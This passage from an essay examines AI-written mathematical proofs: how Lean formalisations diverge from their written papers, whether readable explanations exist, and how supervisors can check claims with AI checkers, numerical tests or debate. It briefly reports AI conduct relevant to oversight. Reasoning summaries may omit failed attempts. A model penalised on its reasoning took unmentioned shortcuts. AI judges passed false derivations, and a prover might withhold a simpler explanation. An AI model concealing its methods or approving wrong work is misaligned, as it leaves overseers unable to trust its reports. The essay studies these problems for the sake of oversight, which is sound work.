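The other mismatch is more substantial and occurs in a proof that two solutions of the constructed problem must have the same velocity. The written proof bounds a pressure term using one measure of the size of the difference between the velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and it does not imply the written bound. The two proofs use different inequalities, and the Lean proof does not use a published theorem that the written one cites. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the written bound holds only at almost every moment.

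GPT-6 Astra Ultra described each mismatch in just over three minutes, although the researchers had named the passage in their prompts and said they suspected a problem. Bastounis and colleagues also compared the text and code by hand, which they found delicate and very slow. They expect OpenAI's proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, to contain substantial mistranslations as well, but have made only a preliminary examination of it.

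One possible reply is that OpenAI describes the code in its repository as formalising the "results presented in" the two papers, which most naturally means the theorems and not every argument for them. The certificate also provides some evidence about the written proof. Where a written lemma has a Lean counterpart at least as strong, the kernel has confirmed that the lemma is true. But a reader does not know which lemmas these are until somebody has compared the written lemmas with the Lean ones.

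### Code that proves less than the paper

Some of the Lean code in OpenAI's October release did not state the main theorem of the paper it accompanied. Buzzard's 38 or so cases make up roughly 13 per cent of the results with Lean code. The example he gives on Xena is a paper proving Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. A ring is a kind of algebraic system, and its multiplicity at a point is a number that measures how badly behaved it is there. The conjecture is that multiplicity cannot fall when one passes to a larger ring of a suitable kind. The paper proves this without restrictions on dimension or on the type of arithmetic involved, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

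Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in its own right and stresses that OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorem. He guesses that the company published before some formalisations were finished. A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes there is the same fault in the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture about describing spaces algebraically.

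Some written proofs in the release contained errors. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) recorded that OpenAI had repaired 14 of them within four days. Buzzard attributes the three withdrawals, all of papers without Lean code, to a sign error. Lean code would not necessarily have exposed such a mistake, because if a theorem is true despite a wrong sign in its written proof, a system can correct the sign in Lean and leave the written proof unchanged.

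OpenAI was more explicit about its next major result. On 5 December it released six papers and a Lean proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture says that any smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere can be matched to it smoothly in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the lead paper distinguishes its counterexamples from the standard sphere using Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory. OpenAI says the Lean proof instead counts solutions, called monopoles, of certain equations from physics. The Lean proof covers one counterexample and leaves out the papers' further result that infinitely many exist.

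A reader who wants to learn the checked argument should therefore probably not begin with the lead paper. The six papers use both routes, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), so the ones on monopoles are likely closer to the code.

### The text, the certificate and the route of discovery

A system can also find a result by a route that neither the text nor the code records. People who ask for a "faithful" explanation may therefore have any of three comparisons in mind:

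| Comparison | The Navier–Stokes case | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Text with formal proof | At least two of the estimates differ | Whether the kernel has checked the written argument |
| Formal proof with route of discovery | GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version after other agents had found the proof | Very little, once the kernel has accepted the proof |
| Text with route of discovery | The text is 166 pages long, while the agents sent 2.7 million messages | What the text can tell people about the system |

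A supervisor who only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't need any of these matches. It is enough to audit the formal statement and confirm that the kernel accepts the proof. But if she wants to rely on anything else in the text, she needs the text to match the formal proof. For example, another mathematician might apply Lemma 8.6 to a function with only four extra derivatives, a case that the written lemma covers but the certificate does not.

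How a proof was found matters when people are supervising the system and not just checking the theorem. For example, mathematicians wanted to know whether OpenAI's work drew on that of Alpöge and Buckmaster, who were working on related problems. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. An investigator could not settle this question from any proof, written or formal, and would need records of the training data and of what the agents read and wrote.

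Outsiders seldom get such records. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the October proofs came with the prompts and an account of the model's attempts. OpenAI calls these accounts "reasoning traces", but Leech and colleagues call them compressed summaries. A summary can leave out the failed attempts or the borrowed idea that a supervisor most wants to know about. Even a model's full reasoning can omit such things. Google found that a penalty on reasoning made a model take more shortcuts without mentioning them.

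For overseeing mathematics, then, the match between the explanation and the formal proof is the one most worth ensuring. Supervisors who want to investigate what the system did would do better to keep the original records than to ask for a more faithful account of them.

### Learning from a different proof

An explanation can be sound, and people can learn from it, even if it describes neither the certificate nor how the proof was discovered. In the matrix example, a student learns something from each proof. The written proof shows that the trace of A² is a sum of squares after a change of coordinates, and the same idea immediately covers A⁴ and A⁶. The Lean proof, which adds the squares of all the entries, suggests that the trace of AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, is never negative even when A is not symmetric.

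Lamzouri's proof about the zeros of the zeta function replaces much of Claude's argument, so it is a poor description of what Claude did, but it makes the theorem easier to understand. Mathematicians have never expected a published proof to describe how its author found it.

All this depends on the explanation being sound, and the certificate for a different proof cannot show that it is. A student who learned from the faulty proof about p(x) would think that the graph of p touches the horizontal axis at −1 and crosses it at 1, when it actually crosses at −1 and touches at 1.

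Authors can reduce the danger by saying what a text is for. In an online exchange about AI-written proofs, one participant asked whether the accompanying text should resemble code comments, which convey intuition without rigor, or a conventional proof. Buzzard (2025), in *Discussion*, took the text to mean something that looks like a mathematics paper. Informal comments can be useful even if they follow the code only loosely, but a text that looks like a paper will lead many readers to assume that the kernel has checked each step.

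### Linking each lemma to the code

A blueprint is a written proof divided into definitions and lemmas, each linked to the Lean declaration that is meant to express it. It usually includes a graph that shows which lemmas depend on which others and uses colour to mark those that already have formal proofs. Teams often write the blueprint before the code and use it to divide up the work. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a formalisation of an older theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, has companion notes that link the exposition and a dependency graph to the declarations.

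Blueprints make missing results easy to spot. In a blueprint for the Lech paper, the main theorem would have either no link or a link to code that states something else. A reader who followed the link from Lemma 8.6 could also see that the code has five derivatives and the text has four.

Software can confirm that a Lean declaration with the right name exists, but a person has to judge whether it means the same as the written lemma. Someone must therefore repeat for every lemma the audit that a certificate requires for one statement. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof keeps the number of audits manageable by gathering the unproved part into thirteen hypotheses.

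Even a perfect match between statements does not show that the proofs match. If the matrix theorem is a single entry in a blueprint, the entry will look correct even though the text and the code prove it differently. In September 2025, Poiroux (2025) opened *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, about an AI-written formalisation of a strong form of the prime number theorem. The formalisation followed a blueprint written by people, and one of the first comments was about the formalisation's "monster proof bodies". A longer proof behind a blueprint link has more places where it can depart from the text.

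Dividing the text into smaller lemmas reduces that room, and Lean can also list the declarations each proof uses. If the written matrix proof had a separate lemma about changing coordinates, the list would show that the Lean proof never uses it. This comparison also matters for OpenAI's code, where Bastounis and colleagues found a formal pressure estimate that does not appear to contribute to the proof of the final theorem. A blueprint could correctly mark that estimate as proved and still mislead readers about how the proof works.

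### Formalising the explanation itself

A stricter method is to fix the intermediate claims of the text before the system starts proving anything. A person approves the Lean version of each claim, and the system may fill in the steps between them but may not alter them. In the example about p(x), the faulty factorisation would have to appear in the code:

```
-- The factorisation in the text. Lean rejects this.
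example (x : ℝ) : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by ring

-- The corrected factorisation. Lean accepts this.
example (x : ℝ) : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
```

The word `ring` calls a routine that checks algebraic identities. The system cannot replace the first line with the second without showing the change, so the mistake becomes visible.

This method catches false intermediate claims and many gaps. It cannot test whether the text emphasises the right idea, and the system can still prove an approved claim by a different argument from the one in the text. A failed proof attempt may mean only that the translation was bad or the system stopped too early.

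The approved claims are also only as good as their translations. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of theorem-proving systems usually supply the formal statement, whereas a system translating from ordinary language has to write it. The person who wrote the text knows what each claim should mean but may not read Lean well. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) describes a student with little practice in proof assistants who turned to Claude to formalise a paper.

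Relying on another AI system to make the comparison has worked badly at least once. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and it relied mainly on AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful. Meta reported having formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who examined that book and could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error.

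They also argue that no system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is x + y = n, then x = n and y = 0 always solve it, so no such n exists and the remark has no meaning. But a Lean translation can still compile, because Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, which makes r equal to 1.

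No program can decide for every equation whether such an n exists, even if it could solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. From this and related results, Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem.

This rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly, but it is a much weaker objection to checking one particular paper. Programmers can prove that many individual programs stop, although no method works for all programs. Likewise, a translator can require the author to prove that n exists before it continues, as a careful referee would.

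### Translating the code back

In independent back-translation, a system that has not seen the written proof reads the Lean code and explains it in ordinary mathematics. Somebody then compares that explanation with the written proof. This can reveal a change of method inside a lemma, which a blueprint may not show. For the matrix theorem, the new explanation would not mention a change of coordinates.

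The translator should preferably also get the code without comments and with neutral names, so that it has to work from the code itself. If Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem is named `FermatsLastTheorem`, a system may write out the famous theorem from memory and overlook that the code allows zeros.

Bastounis and colleagues object that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to establish that the new account is faithful to the code and that its reasoning matches the original text. They are right that agreement between the accounts is not proof. But the mistake about p(x) would go unnoticed only if the back-translator read a double root at 1 in the code and wrote −1, reintroducing the error that the first system had removed. That is unlikely if the back-translator has never seen the original text, though agreement is weaker evidence when the mistake is a common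 one.

Torres notes that the Riemann proof avoided the mismatch at first because there was no written proof. People have since used AI to write guides from the code, and those guides may not match it. A full back-translation of a proof that size would be far too long for anyone to compare with another text, so mathematicians will have to start with the lemmas they most want to reuse.

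## Does every proof have an explanation that a person could follow?

If a proof is hard to follow only because an AI system wrote it badly, better training or editing can fix it. Neither will help if every proof of a theorem is too long for a person to read. Logicians have known since the 1930s that such theorems exist, but they can rarely identify them.

### Short statements with enormous proofs

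No method can calculate, from the length of a theorem's statement, a maximum length for its shortest Lean proof. If one existed, anyone could use it to find out whether a given computer program will ever stop. If the program does stop, there is a Lean proof of this, because a record of the run is a proof. So one could list every possible proof up to the maximum length and have the kernel check them all. If none of them proved that the program stops, it must run forever. This would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

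The argument shows that for any limit a program could calculate from the length of a statement, some theorem's shortest proof exceeds that limit. This is true even if the limit is ten to the power of the statement's length.

The obvious proof may still be far longer than the shortest one. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a program with only six internal states that stops after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). The obvious proof that it stops is a record of every step, which nobody could write down, but a short argument about the pattern of the program's moves also proves it.

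Gödel announced a related result in 1936, now called the speed-up theorem. It says that some theorems have enormously shorter proofs in a stronger system of axioms than in a weaker one. One example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof in the weaker system with fewer than N symbols", where N is a huge number. If it had such a proof, checking that proof would show, within the weaker system, that the sentence is false, and the system would contradict itself. So if the weaker system is consistent, the sentence is true. A stronger system that assumes this consistency can prove the sentence in about a page. The weaker system can also prove it, by going through every text of fewer than N symbols and confirming that none is a proof of it. But that proof must have at least N symbols, because the sentence is true.

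Nobody would want to prove that sentence for its own sake, but Harvey Friedman found a more natural case about trees (points joined by branches). In any long enough list of trees where the first has at most 11 points, the second at most 12, and so on, some tree fits inside a later one. The usual axioms for whole numbers can prove that some length is enough, but the proof needs at least as many symbols as the number given by an exponential tower of a thousand 2s, while a stronger system has a short proof.

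None of this shows that the theorems mathematicians care about lack explanations a person could follow. Until recently, though, people mostly proved theorems by arguments they could follow, so the theorems they know are a biased sample. AI systems can search beyond that sample, and past experience is a poor guide to what they will find.

The speed-up theorem is partly encouraging, because it shows how much shorter a proof can become when people accept a new principle. However, Lean's logic is already stronger than the set theory most mathematicians use, and the argument from the halting problem applies to any fixed system. In practice, mathematicians shorten proofs mainly with lemmas. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) recounts an inference, described by George Boolos in 1984, that takes a few pages to prove with lemmas. Without them, the proof would not fit in the physical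 universe. Someone who saw only the start of the long proof would have no reason to suspect that the short one existed.

### A short account of a long proof

A long proof can have a short explanation. A reader who follows the argument about Gödel's sentence can see in advance that the search through every shorter text will fail, so she knows why the long proof works without reading it. A short account of the 200-terabyte proof about coloured numbers explains much less. It describes how the solver ruled out colourings, but she still has to rely on the machine for the result.

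*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the atlas of the Riemann proof, includes a section called "The proof in three sentences". A number theorist can learn from it how the parts fit together. It names the tools used for the hard bound on the primes, such as theta lifts and estimates from Iwasawa theory (a branch of number theory), but doesn't show why they give the bound. She could repeat the three sentences to a colleague without either of them understanding the theorem much better. The useful test for a supervisor is whether an account lets her see why the hardest step works.

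### The Riemann proof after five days

The Riemann proof was about 17 million lines long, and when it came out it seemed a good candidate for a proof that nobody could ever read. Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, quotes a nightmare that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich had described two years earlier, in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines of incomprehensible code.

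Volunteers first tried deleting code that the final theorems did not use. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this could remove only about 8 per cent, and that the reduced version never compiled. Further trimming had removed about a fifth by 26 November, according to Dehaye's count in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (2026). The volunteers found that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest built the tools it needed, many of them established theories that specialists already knew but Mathlib did not yet contain.

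Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic got much further by rewriting the proof, though Sernau disclosed only an outline of the method. He replaced the definitions with what they stood for, which gave one long argument, then looked for simplifications and grouped the result into definitions again. Suppose two files prove the same fact under different names, and later files use both. Deleting unused code would keep both versions, but the repetition is visible once the definitions are written out. Some parts needed new arguments, including one that removed everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, an old problem about number systems built from roots of 1. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people suggested directions.

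The compact version has about 76,000 lines of code, and the readable one has about 300,000 and a guide to navigating it. Jay says that compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented server, while an ordinary machine can build the new version in an hour or two. Jay also estimates that a written version of the compact proof would run to nearly 1,300 pages, but this is scaled down from Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages. Scaling from the real length of about 60,000 pages gives roughly 310. The true number is probably higher, because the compact code packs more into each line, but specialists do read proofs of several hundred pages.

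The proof may be even shorter than 76,000 lines. Jay quotes an online commenter who claimed to have about 70 per cent of it in 35,000 lines, using a single AI agent on a $100 subscription. At that rate the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines, but an unfinished proof is weak evidence, and the remaining part may be the hardest.

More than 99.5 per cent of the original length, then, was due to how the proof was written. It is much less clear that anybody understands the theorem better. Jay reports that, according to the project's own description, no mathematician has read the new version through, and no paper accompanies it. On 24 November, the day before the rewrite, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). The rewrite did help Holtz, whose derivation built partly on the shortened code, but it has not yet helped with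 the hard bound.

Dehaye, who once worked on the zeta function, found the new proof much shorter but not elegant. By 27 November, contributors had made more than 2,000 further changes to the readable version. It still had about 480,000 lines, including comments, and the number of declarations that the final theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5 per cent. Dehaye thinks small edits no longer help but a large change might. He had a candidate, an algebraic identity called Giambelli's identity, but it does not shorten the proof by itself.

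### Measuring repetition in AI-written proofs

The Riemann proof is only one case, so Aryal looked for a general pattern by measuring how well authors use intermediate claims to avoid repeating themselves. He compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of 524 and compared about 26,000 of their proofs with about 143,000 from Mathlib. He measured the chain of elementary steps that the kernel checks, so layout and naming did not affect the result.

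Suppose a proof takes 400 steps if every intermediate claim is proved afresh wherever the author uses it. Proving each repeated piece once and giving it a name, whenever that saves space, would bring the proof down to 100 steps. The author's own claims, leaving out any that save nothing, bring it down to 200. The proof could have been halved twice, and its author has halved it once, so the author has used 50 per cent of the available compression. In symbols, with S = 400, A = 200 and G = 100, the share is

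log₂(S/A) / log₂(S/G) = 1/2.

For a whole collection, Aryal adds up the top line over all the proofs, does the same with the bottom line, and then divides. These are his main results:

| Collection | Compression used | Same, in proofs that call no automation | Proofs made longer by their own claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% | 40% |
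| Math Inc's sphere packing | 14% | 33% | 50% |

The second column of figures deals with ready-made routines such as `omega`, which generate long, repetitive stretches of proof that no author can tidy up. OpenAI's proofs call these routines five times as often as Mathlib's do, which explains much of the gap but not all of it. The comparison includes human research projects because Mathlib is a demanding standard, since reviewers polish everything in it. Aryal also compared proofs of similar size and found that Mathlib's did better, except among the smallest.

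The percentages make the difference sound larger than it is. Aryal's averages imply that naming every repeated piece would shorten an OpenAI proof by about 8 per cent and a Mathlib proof by about 3 per cent. Both kinds of author achieve about 2 percentage points of that saving. The AI system therefore leaves more repetition behind, but removing all of it would not make an unreadable proof readable.

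The measure also counts only identical repetitions within a single proof, so it cannot detect where a more general lemma, the kind mathematicians usually write, would cover several different cases. When Aryal treated each project's lemmas as intermediate claims, the difference between OpenAI and Mathlib was no longer statistically significant. His results are good evidence that AI-written proofs need editing, but they do not show how much a person would understand after the editing.

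### Different routes or more detail

An AI-written proof might be hard to follow because its approach is unfamiliar or because it spells out a familiar approach in tiresome detail. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, tried to tell these apart by having three AI models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, a model received the statement and the earlier results it could cite, but not Euclid's proof. Three of the five runs used Claude Opus 4.6.

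The researchers compared the citations in each AI proof with those in Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid. They divided the number of results that both proofs cited by the number that at least one of them cited, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The Claude Opus runs scored about 0.68 against one another but about 0.37 against Euclid. About 40 per cent of the AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 per cent of Euclid's. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up", because the models tend to rebuild an argument from basic facts where Euclid cites a later theorem that already contains it.

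Most of the difference was in the amount of detail. An AI judge, with experts checking some of its decisions, found that about 68 per cent of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's route with more or less detail, while 27 per cent took a different valid route. Only 34 of the 465 proofs by the newer Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route, compared with 161 by GPT-6 Astra. Different routes were more common for propositions with long human proofs, which is a little worrying for research mathematics.

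Some of the gap arises because the researchers told the models to list everything they used, whereas Euclid often leaves obvious assumptions unstated. The experiment could not have found a theorem without a proof that people can follow, because people have followed proofs of every proposition in the *Elements* for two thousand years. It does suggest that an editor could make many AI-written proofs easier to follow by replacing runs of basic steps with citations.

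Macbeth recommends a style of formal proof that does something similar. She cleaned up AI-generated Lean proofs of competition problems by hand and found that much of the text was irrelevant, partly because the systems underused Lean's automatic routines. In her preferred style, a proof has a few steps, and each calls a standard algorithm whose purpose the reader knows.

One of her examples is a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, show that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) is never negative. Her proof begins with this expression:

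(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)²

Any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, so brackets such as a + b − c are positive. Squares are never negative, so the whole expression cannot be negative. Multiplying it out and halving it gives the expression in the problem. A routine can do the multiplication, and a person can follow the argument in a minute.

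Macbeth describes this style as "hard to write but easy to read". An algorithm that the reader understands handles the tedious part, which leaves less to read, although the kernel still checks a long chain of steps. Readers may still wonder how anybody thought of that expression, so a proof can be readable without explaining where its main idea came from. Macbeth's AI examples date from early 2025 or before, and she saw few AI-generated proofs in this style. The systems she examined were not rewarded for short or well-written proofs, so the clumsiness of their output is weak evidence of what better training could achieve.

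### Gowers's test

In August 2026 Timothy Gowers proposed a stricter standard than readability. According to Gamburd, Gowers thought most of AI's successes in mathematics so far were counterexamples, which systems had found by drawing on broad knowledge and trying many approaches that people would have thought unlikely to work. He wanted to see theorems proved by new and surprising methods that "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural".

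Gowers was asking how good AI systems are at mathematics, but his test also bears on whether an explanation exists. If a method comes to seem natural, somebody must have found a way of understanding it that people can follow. Tao's reconstruction of the Jacobian counterexample explained most of it but left one choice unexplained.

A method that fails the test today may pass it later, because what seems natural depends on what readers are used to. For example, many good mathematicians once thought negative and complex numbers were absurd.

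Gamburd expects AI systems to produce proofs "not merely unread but unreadable", with so many cases and connections that nobody could grasp them in a lifetime. There is good reason to expect such proofs when training rewards only whether a proof checker accepts them, but the same theorems may also have readable proofs.

The ideas behind a proof may be a better guide than its length to whether a person could follow an explanation of it. Torres notes that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. People developed that mathematics and can teach it, so specialists will probably be able to follow an account of each part, even if no one person can follow every part.

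A proof that used no human theory would be a harder case. Gamburd describes a test by Peter Sarnak in which a system has to settle the Ramanujan conjecture without access to any outside data or theory. People proved the conjecture, a deep statement in number theory, with elaborate theories. Sarnak expects systems to fail. If one succeeded, he says, mathematicians would know that important statements were true without understanding why.

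### What would show that no explanation exists

The most direct evidence that a theorem has no proof a person could follow would be a proof that all its proofs are too long to read. For any given length, one could in principle settle this by checking every text up to that length. But a 1,000-page book has about three million characters, and with 100 symbols there are 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts of that size, far too many to check. Logicians have methods that avoid this search for sentences like Gödel's and Friedman's, but they depend on the special form of those sentences, and nobody has made them work for a statement like the Riemann hypothesis.

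Even such a result would not rule out an explanation that a person could follow. It would apply to one system of axioms, and a stronger system might allow a short proof, as with Friedman's trees. A person might also understand a long proof through a short account of why it works.

Usually, the only evidence that a proof has no explanation people could follow will be that they have looked for one and not found it. This evidence can be weak, as the history of invariants shows. An invariant is an expression in a polynomial's coefficients, such as b² − 4ac, that stays essentially the same when the variables change in certain ways. In 1868 Paul Gordan showed by long calculations that all the invariants of a polynomial in two variables can be built from a finite list. For twenty years, other mathematicians largely failed to extend his calculations to more variables. Then David Hilbert used a new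 idea to prove the result for any number of variables in a few pages, without the calculations. People could follow his original proof, but it did not produce the list, as the calculations would have.

The four-colour theorem is better evidence of a real limit, because many people have looked for a simpler proof over several decades. In 1997 Neil Robertson and colleagues reduced the number of patches to 633, which is still too many for a person to check by hand. But most of these attempts were made without capable AI systems, and the experiments on training systems to be legible have used only school arithmetic. Failure to find a simpler proof would be stronger evidence of a limit if systems that reliably explained comparable theorems could not explain this one, or if several groups starting from different ideas all got stuck at about the same proof length. There is far less evidence of a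 limit for the Riemann proof, because the plateau that Dehaye described had lasted only two days.

A supervisor should give little weight to a prover's statement that its proof has no simpler explanation. The prover may not have looked for one, or may be withholding one. She can have other systems try to simplify the proof, since the kernel will reject any version that no longer proves the theorem.

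## What happens where no machine can certify the answer?

A supervisor who can check a proof with a kernel does not have to trust anything else, including the system that wrote the proof and any explanation that came with it. Often she has no kernel to use. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, about 45 per cent of the 722 papers that OpenAI posted on 6 October came with Lean code, so nearly 400 did not. Outside mathematics, no program can certify that a drug is safe, that an economic forecast is sound or that a new AI system will not deceive its users. In such cases, an explanation may be the only support a person has for the claim.

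### One wrong sign

OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers, none of which had Lean code, within a day of their release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three is dated 18 September, so any checks OpenAI ran in the nearly three weeks before the release missed the error.

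Such an error can be hard to see. Suppose an argument has to divide by x² − 4x − 5, and its author miscopies the last sign and writes x² − 4x + 5. The new expression equals (x − 2)² + 1, so it is never zero and the division looks safe. Every later line follows correctly from the line before. But the original expression is zero when x is 5 or −1, and the argument fails there. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which one wrong intermediate claim can leave the rest of a proof locally valid but globally unsound, with no visible sign of the error.

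People quickly found a fatal mistake in three of the nearly 400 papers, or less than 1 per cent, but the share that contain one could be much higher. The papers also depend on one another, so a reader who checks one carefully may still be relying on an error in another.

Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, calls the proofs "fiendishly hard to parse" and thinks OpenAI has avoided its duty to explain them. In her view, anyone who proves a result must at least explain what they did and which steps are new, and so must an expert who prompts an AI system for one. Her complaint is mostly about scholarship, but it also matters for supervision, because when a paper has neither a certificate nor an author who has worked through it, the reader has only the text to rely on.

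### Masullo's draft

AI systems can also help readers find mistakes, as they did with Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had worked on it for about twelve years, starting as a graduate student under Brian Conrad at Stanford. When Ravi Vakil posted the draft on 20 November, he wrote that it was "so far looking good". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that many number theorists were withholding judgement because an earlier proof that Masullo had worked on did not hold up.

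Readers using AI models reported problems within hours. The Chinese news report *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (财联社, 2026) lists three, taken from a summary by the mathematician John Baez: a key calculation may be wrong, one inference does not hold, and the part that should derive the final conclusion contains only placeholder text. Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve the problems before anyone could accept the proof, according to IANS (2026). Conrad said the manuscript was undergoing heavy revision.

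This was an unfair comparison of human and AI checking. Masullo had planned to spend about another year on the draft, knew that it contained many errors and said it was not fit to circulate. Vakil released it only because Alpöge had announced his own proof that day. Conrad may well have known about some of the gaps already.

Kernels have accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and according to IANS he says the same work also proves the generalised version for a family of related functions. But a certificate for his proof can't show whether Masullo's argument works or whether the AI models were right about its flaws, so somebody has to read the disputed passages.

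When an AI checker reports a mistake in a proof, the reader knows where to look. Anyone can turn to the page and see a placeholder, and a number theorist can redo a suspect calculation without trusting the model that flagged it. A report that the proof contains no mistakes gives her nothing comparable to check. AI checkers are therefore most dependable when they find fault, and a supervisor has to take their approval largely on trust.

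### How far to trust an AI checker's approval

A good record on proofs whose quality people already know would be one reason to trust a checker's approval, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) tested a grading procedure for AI systems on research-level problems in computational mathematics. With one model, Luna-6, the procedure cut by a factor of up to 2.5 the number of wrong written proofs that the grader passed. However, graders using it also rejected more correct written proofs, and their overall agreement with human evaluators did not improve. On computer code, agreement rose from 54.2 to 63.3 per cent, but the graders still disagreed with the human evaluators on more than a third of the verdicts.

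A supervisor might accept that trade on written proofs, since passing a wrong proof usually does more harm than sending back a correct one. The other known weakness of AI checkers, a tendency to agree with whatever they receive, is harder to accept. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI judges gave near-perfect marks to false derivations. In another, researchers gave models false theorems, and the best model still wrote a confident "proof" about 29 per cent of the time. Those models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better, but a checker that tends to agree is of little use when a proof is wrong, which is when the supervisor needs it.

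Researchers need proofs with known mistakes to measure how well a checker finds them. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a set of competition solutions into which people deliberately inserted errors, so the experimenters can control how subtle each error is. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* instead uses research papers whose authors later corrected them. The checker has to locate the error, and a small AI model determines whether the location matches the author's correction. A checker can get credit for identifying the right theorem but the wrong part of it. Both methods measure performance only on mistakes that somebody inserted or eventually noticed, so they leave out the undetected mistakes that most worry a supervisor.

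Using several checkers helps less when they overlook the same mistakes. If three checkers each miss 20 per cent of mistakes, and fail independently, all three miss the same mistake only 0.8 per cent of the time. But suppose that every current model overlooks one kind of mistake, which makes up a tenth of the total, and that each checker independently misses one in nine of the others. Each checker still misses 20 per cent overall, but all three miss about 10 per cent, more than twelve times as many as before. Adding more checkers would never bring that figure below 10 per cent.

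Real models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. More accurate models overlapped more, as did models with the same developer or underlying design. The evidence is mixed on whether choosing checkers from different companies helps, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The two studies used different tasks and measures. Still, if models come to share more errors as they improve, a panel of different models may protect a supervisor less over time.

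Even a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised "decision models" on grading against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The cause is unclear, and the overlap may look worse than it is, because some of the supposed errors may be cases where human graders disagreed. None of these three studies tested research proofs, where the overlap could be larger or smaller.

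A supervisor gets more from a check that works in a completely different way. Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026), in *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, tested a long, human-written proof in physics. The theorem is that, in chains of tiny quantum magnets in random fields, stretches that block the flow of heat are rare but still common enough to prevent normal conduction. The proof builds such stretches through repeated steps, each of which can fail. Scardicchio and Sondhi ran the steps on a computer for chains of up to 32 magnets and counted the failures.

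Failures became rarer at each stage, as the argument requires. For the weakest interactions, the construction succeeded about a million to ten million times as often as the proof guarantees. Claude helped write the code, but the physicists compared the results with exact calculations for chains of up to 14 magnets, and other people can repeat the test. A calculation on 32 magnets can't prove a theorem about chains of unlimited length, but it would probably have exposed a mistake in the main idea, and it doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds.

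### Debate

Many claims have no numbers to recompute. For those, *AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed that a second AI system look for the weak point and show it to a person. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides which one won. Developers reward the winner and penalize the loser, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

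The judge may need to settle only one small step. Suppose Alice and Bob are AI systems with access to 1,024 receipts. Alice claims the receipts add up to £50,000, and Bob disagrees. Alice must give a total for each half of the pile, and the judge confirms her two totals add up to £50,000. If her claim is false, at least one of those totals is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single receipt. Alice says it is for £1,240, Bob says £240, and the judge reads it to see who is right.

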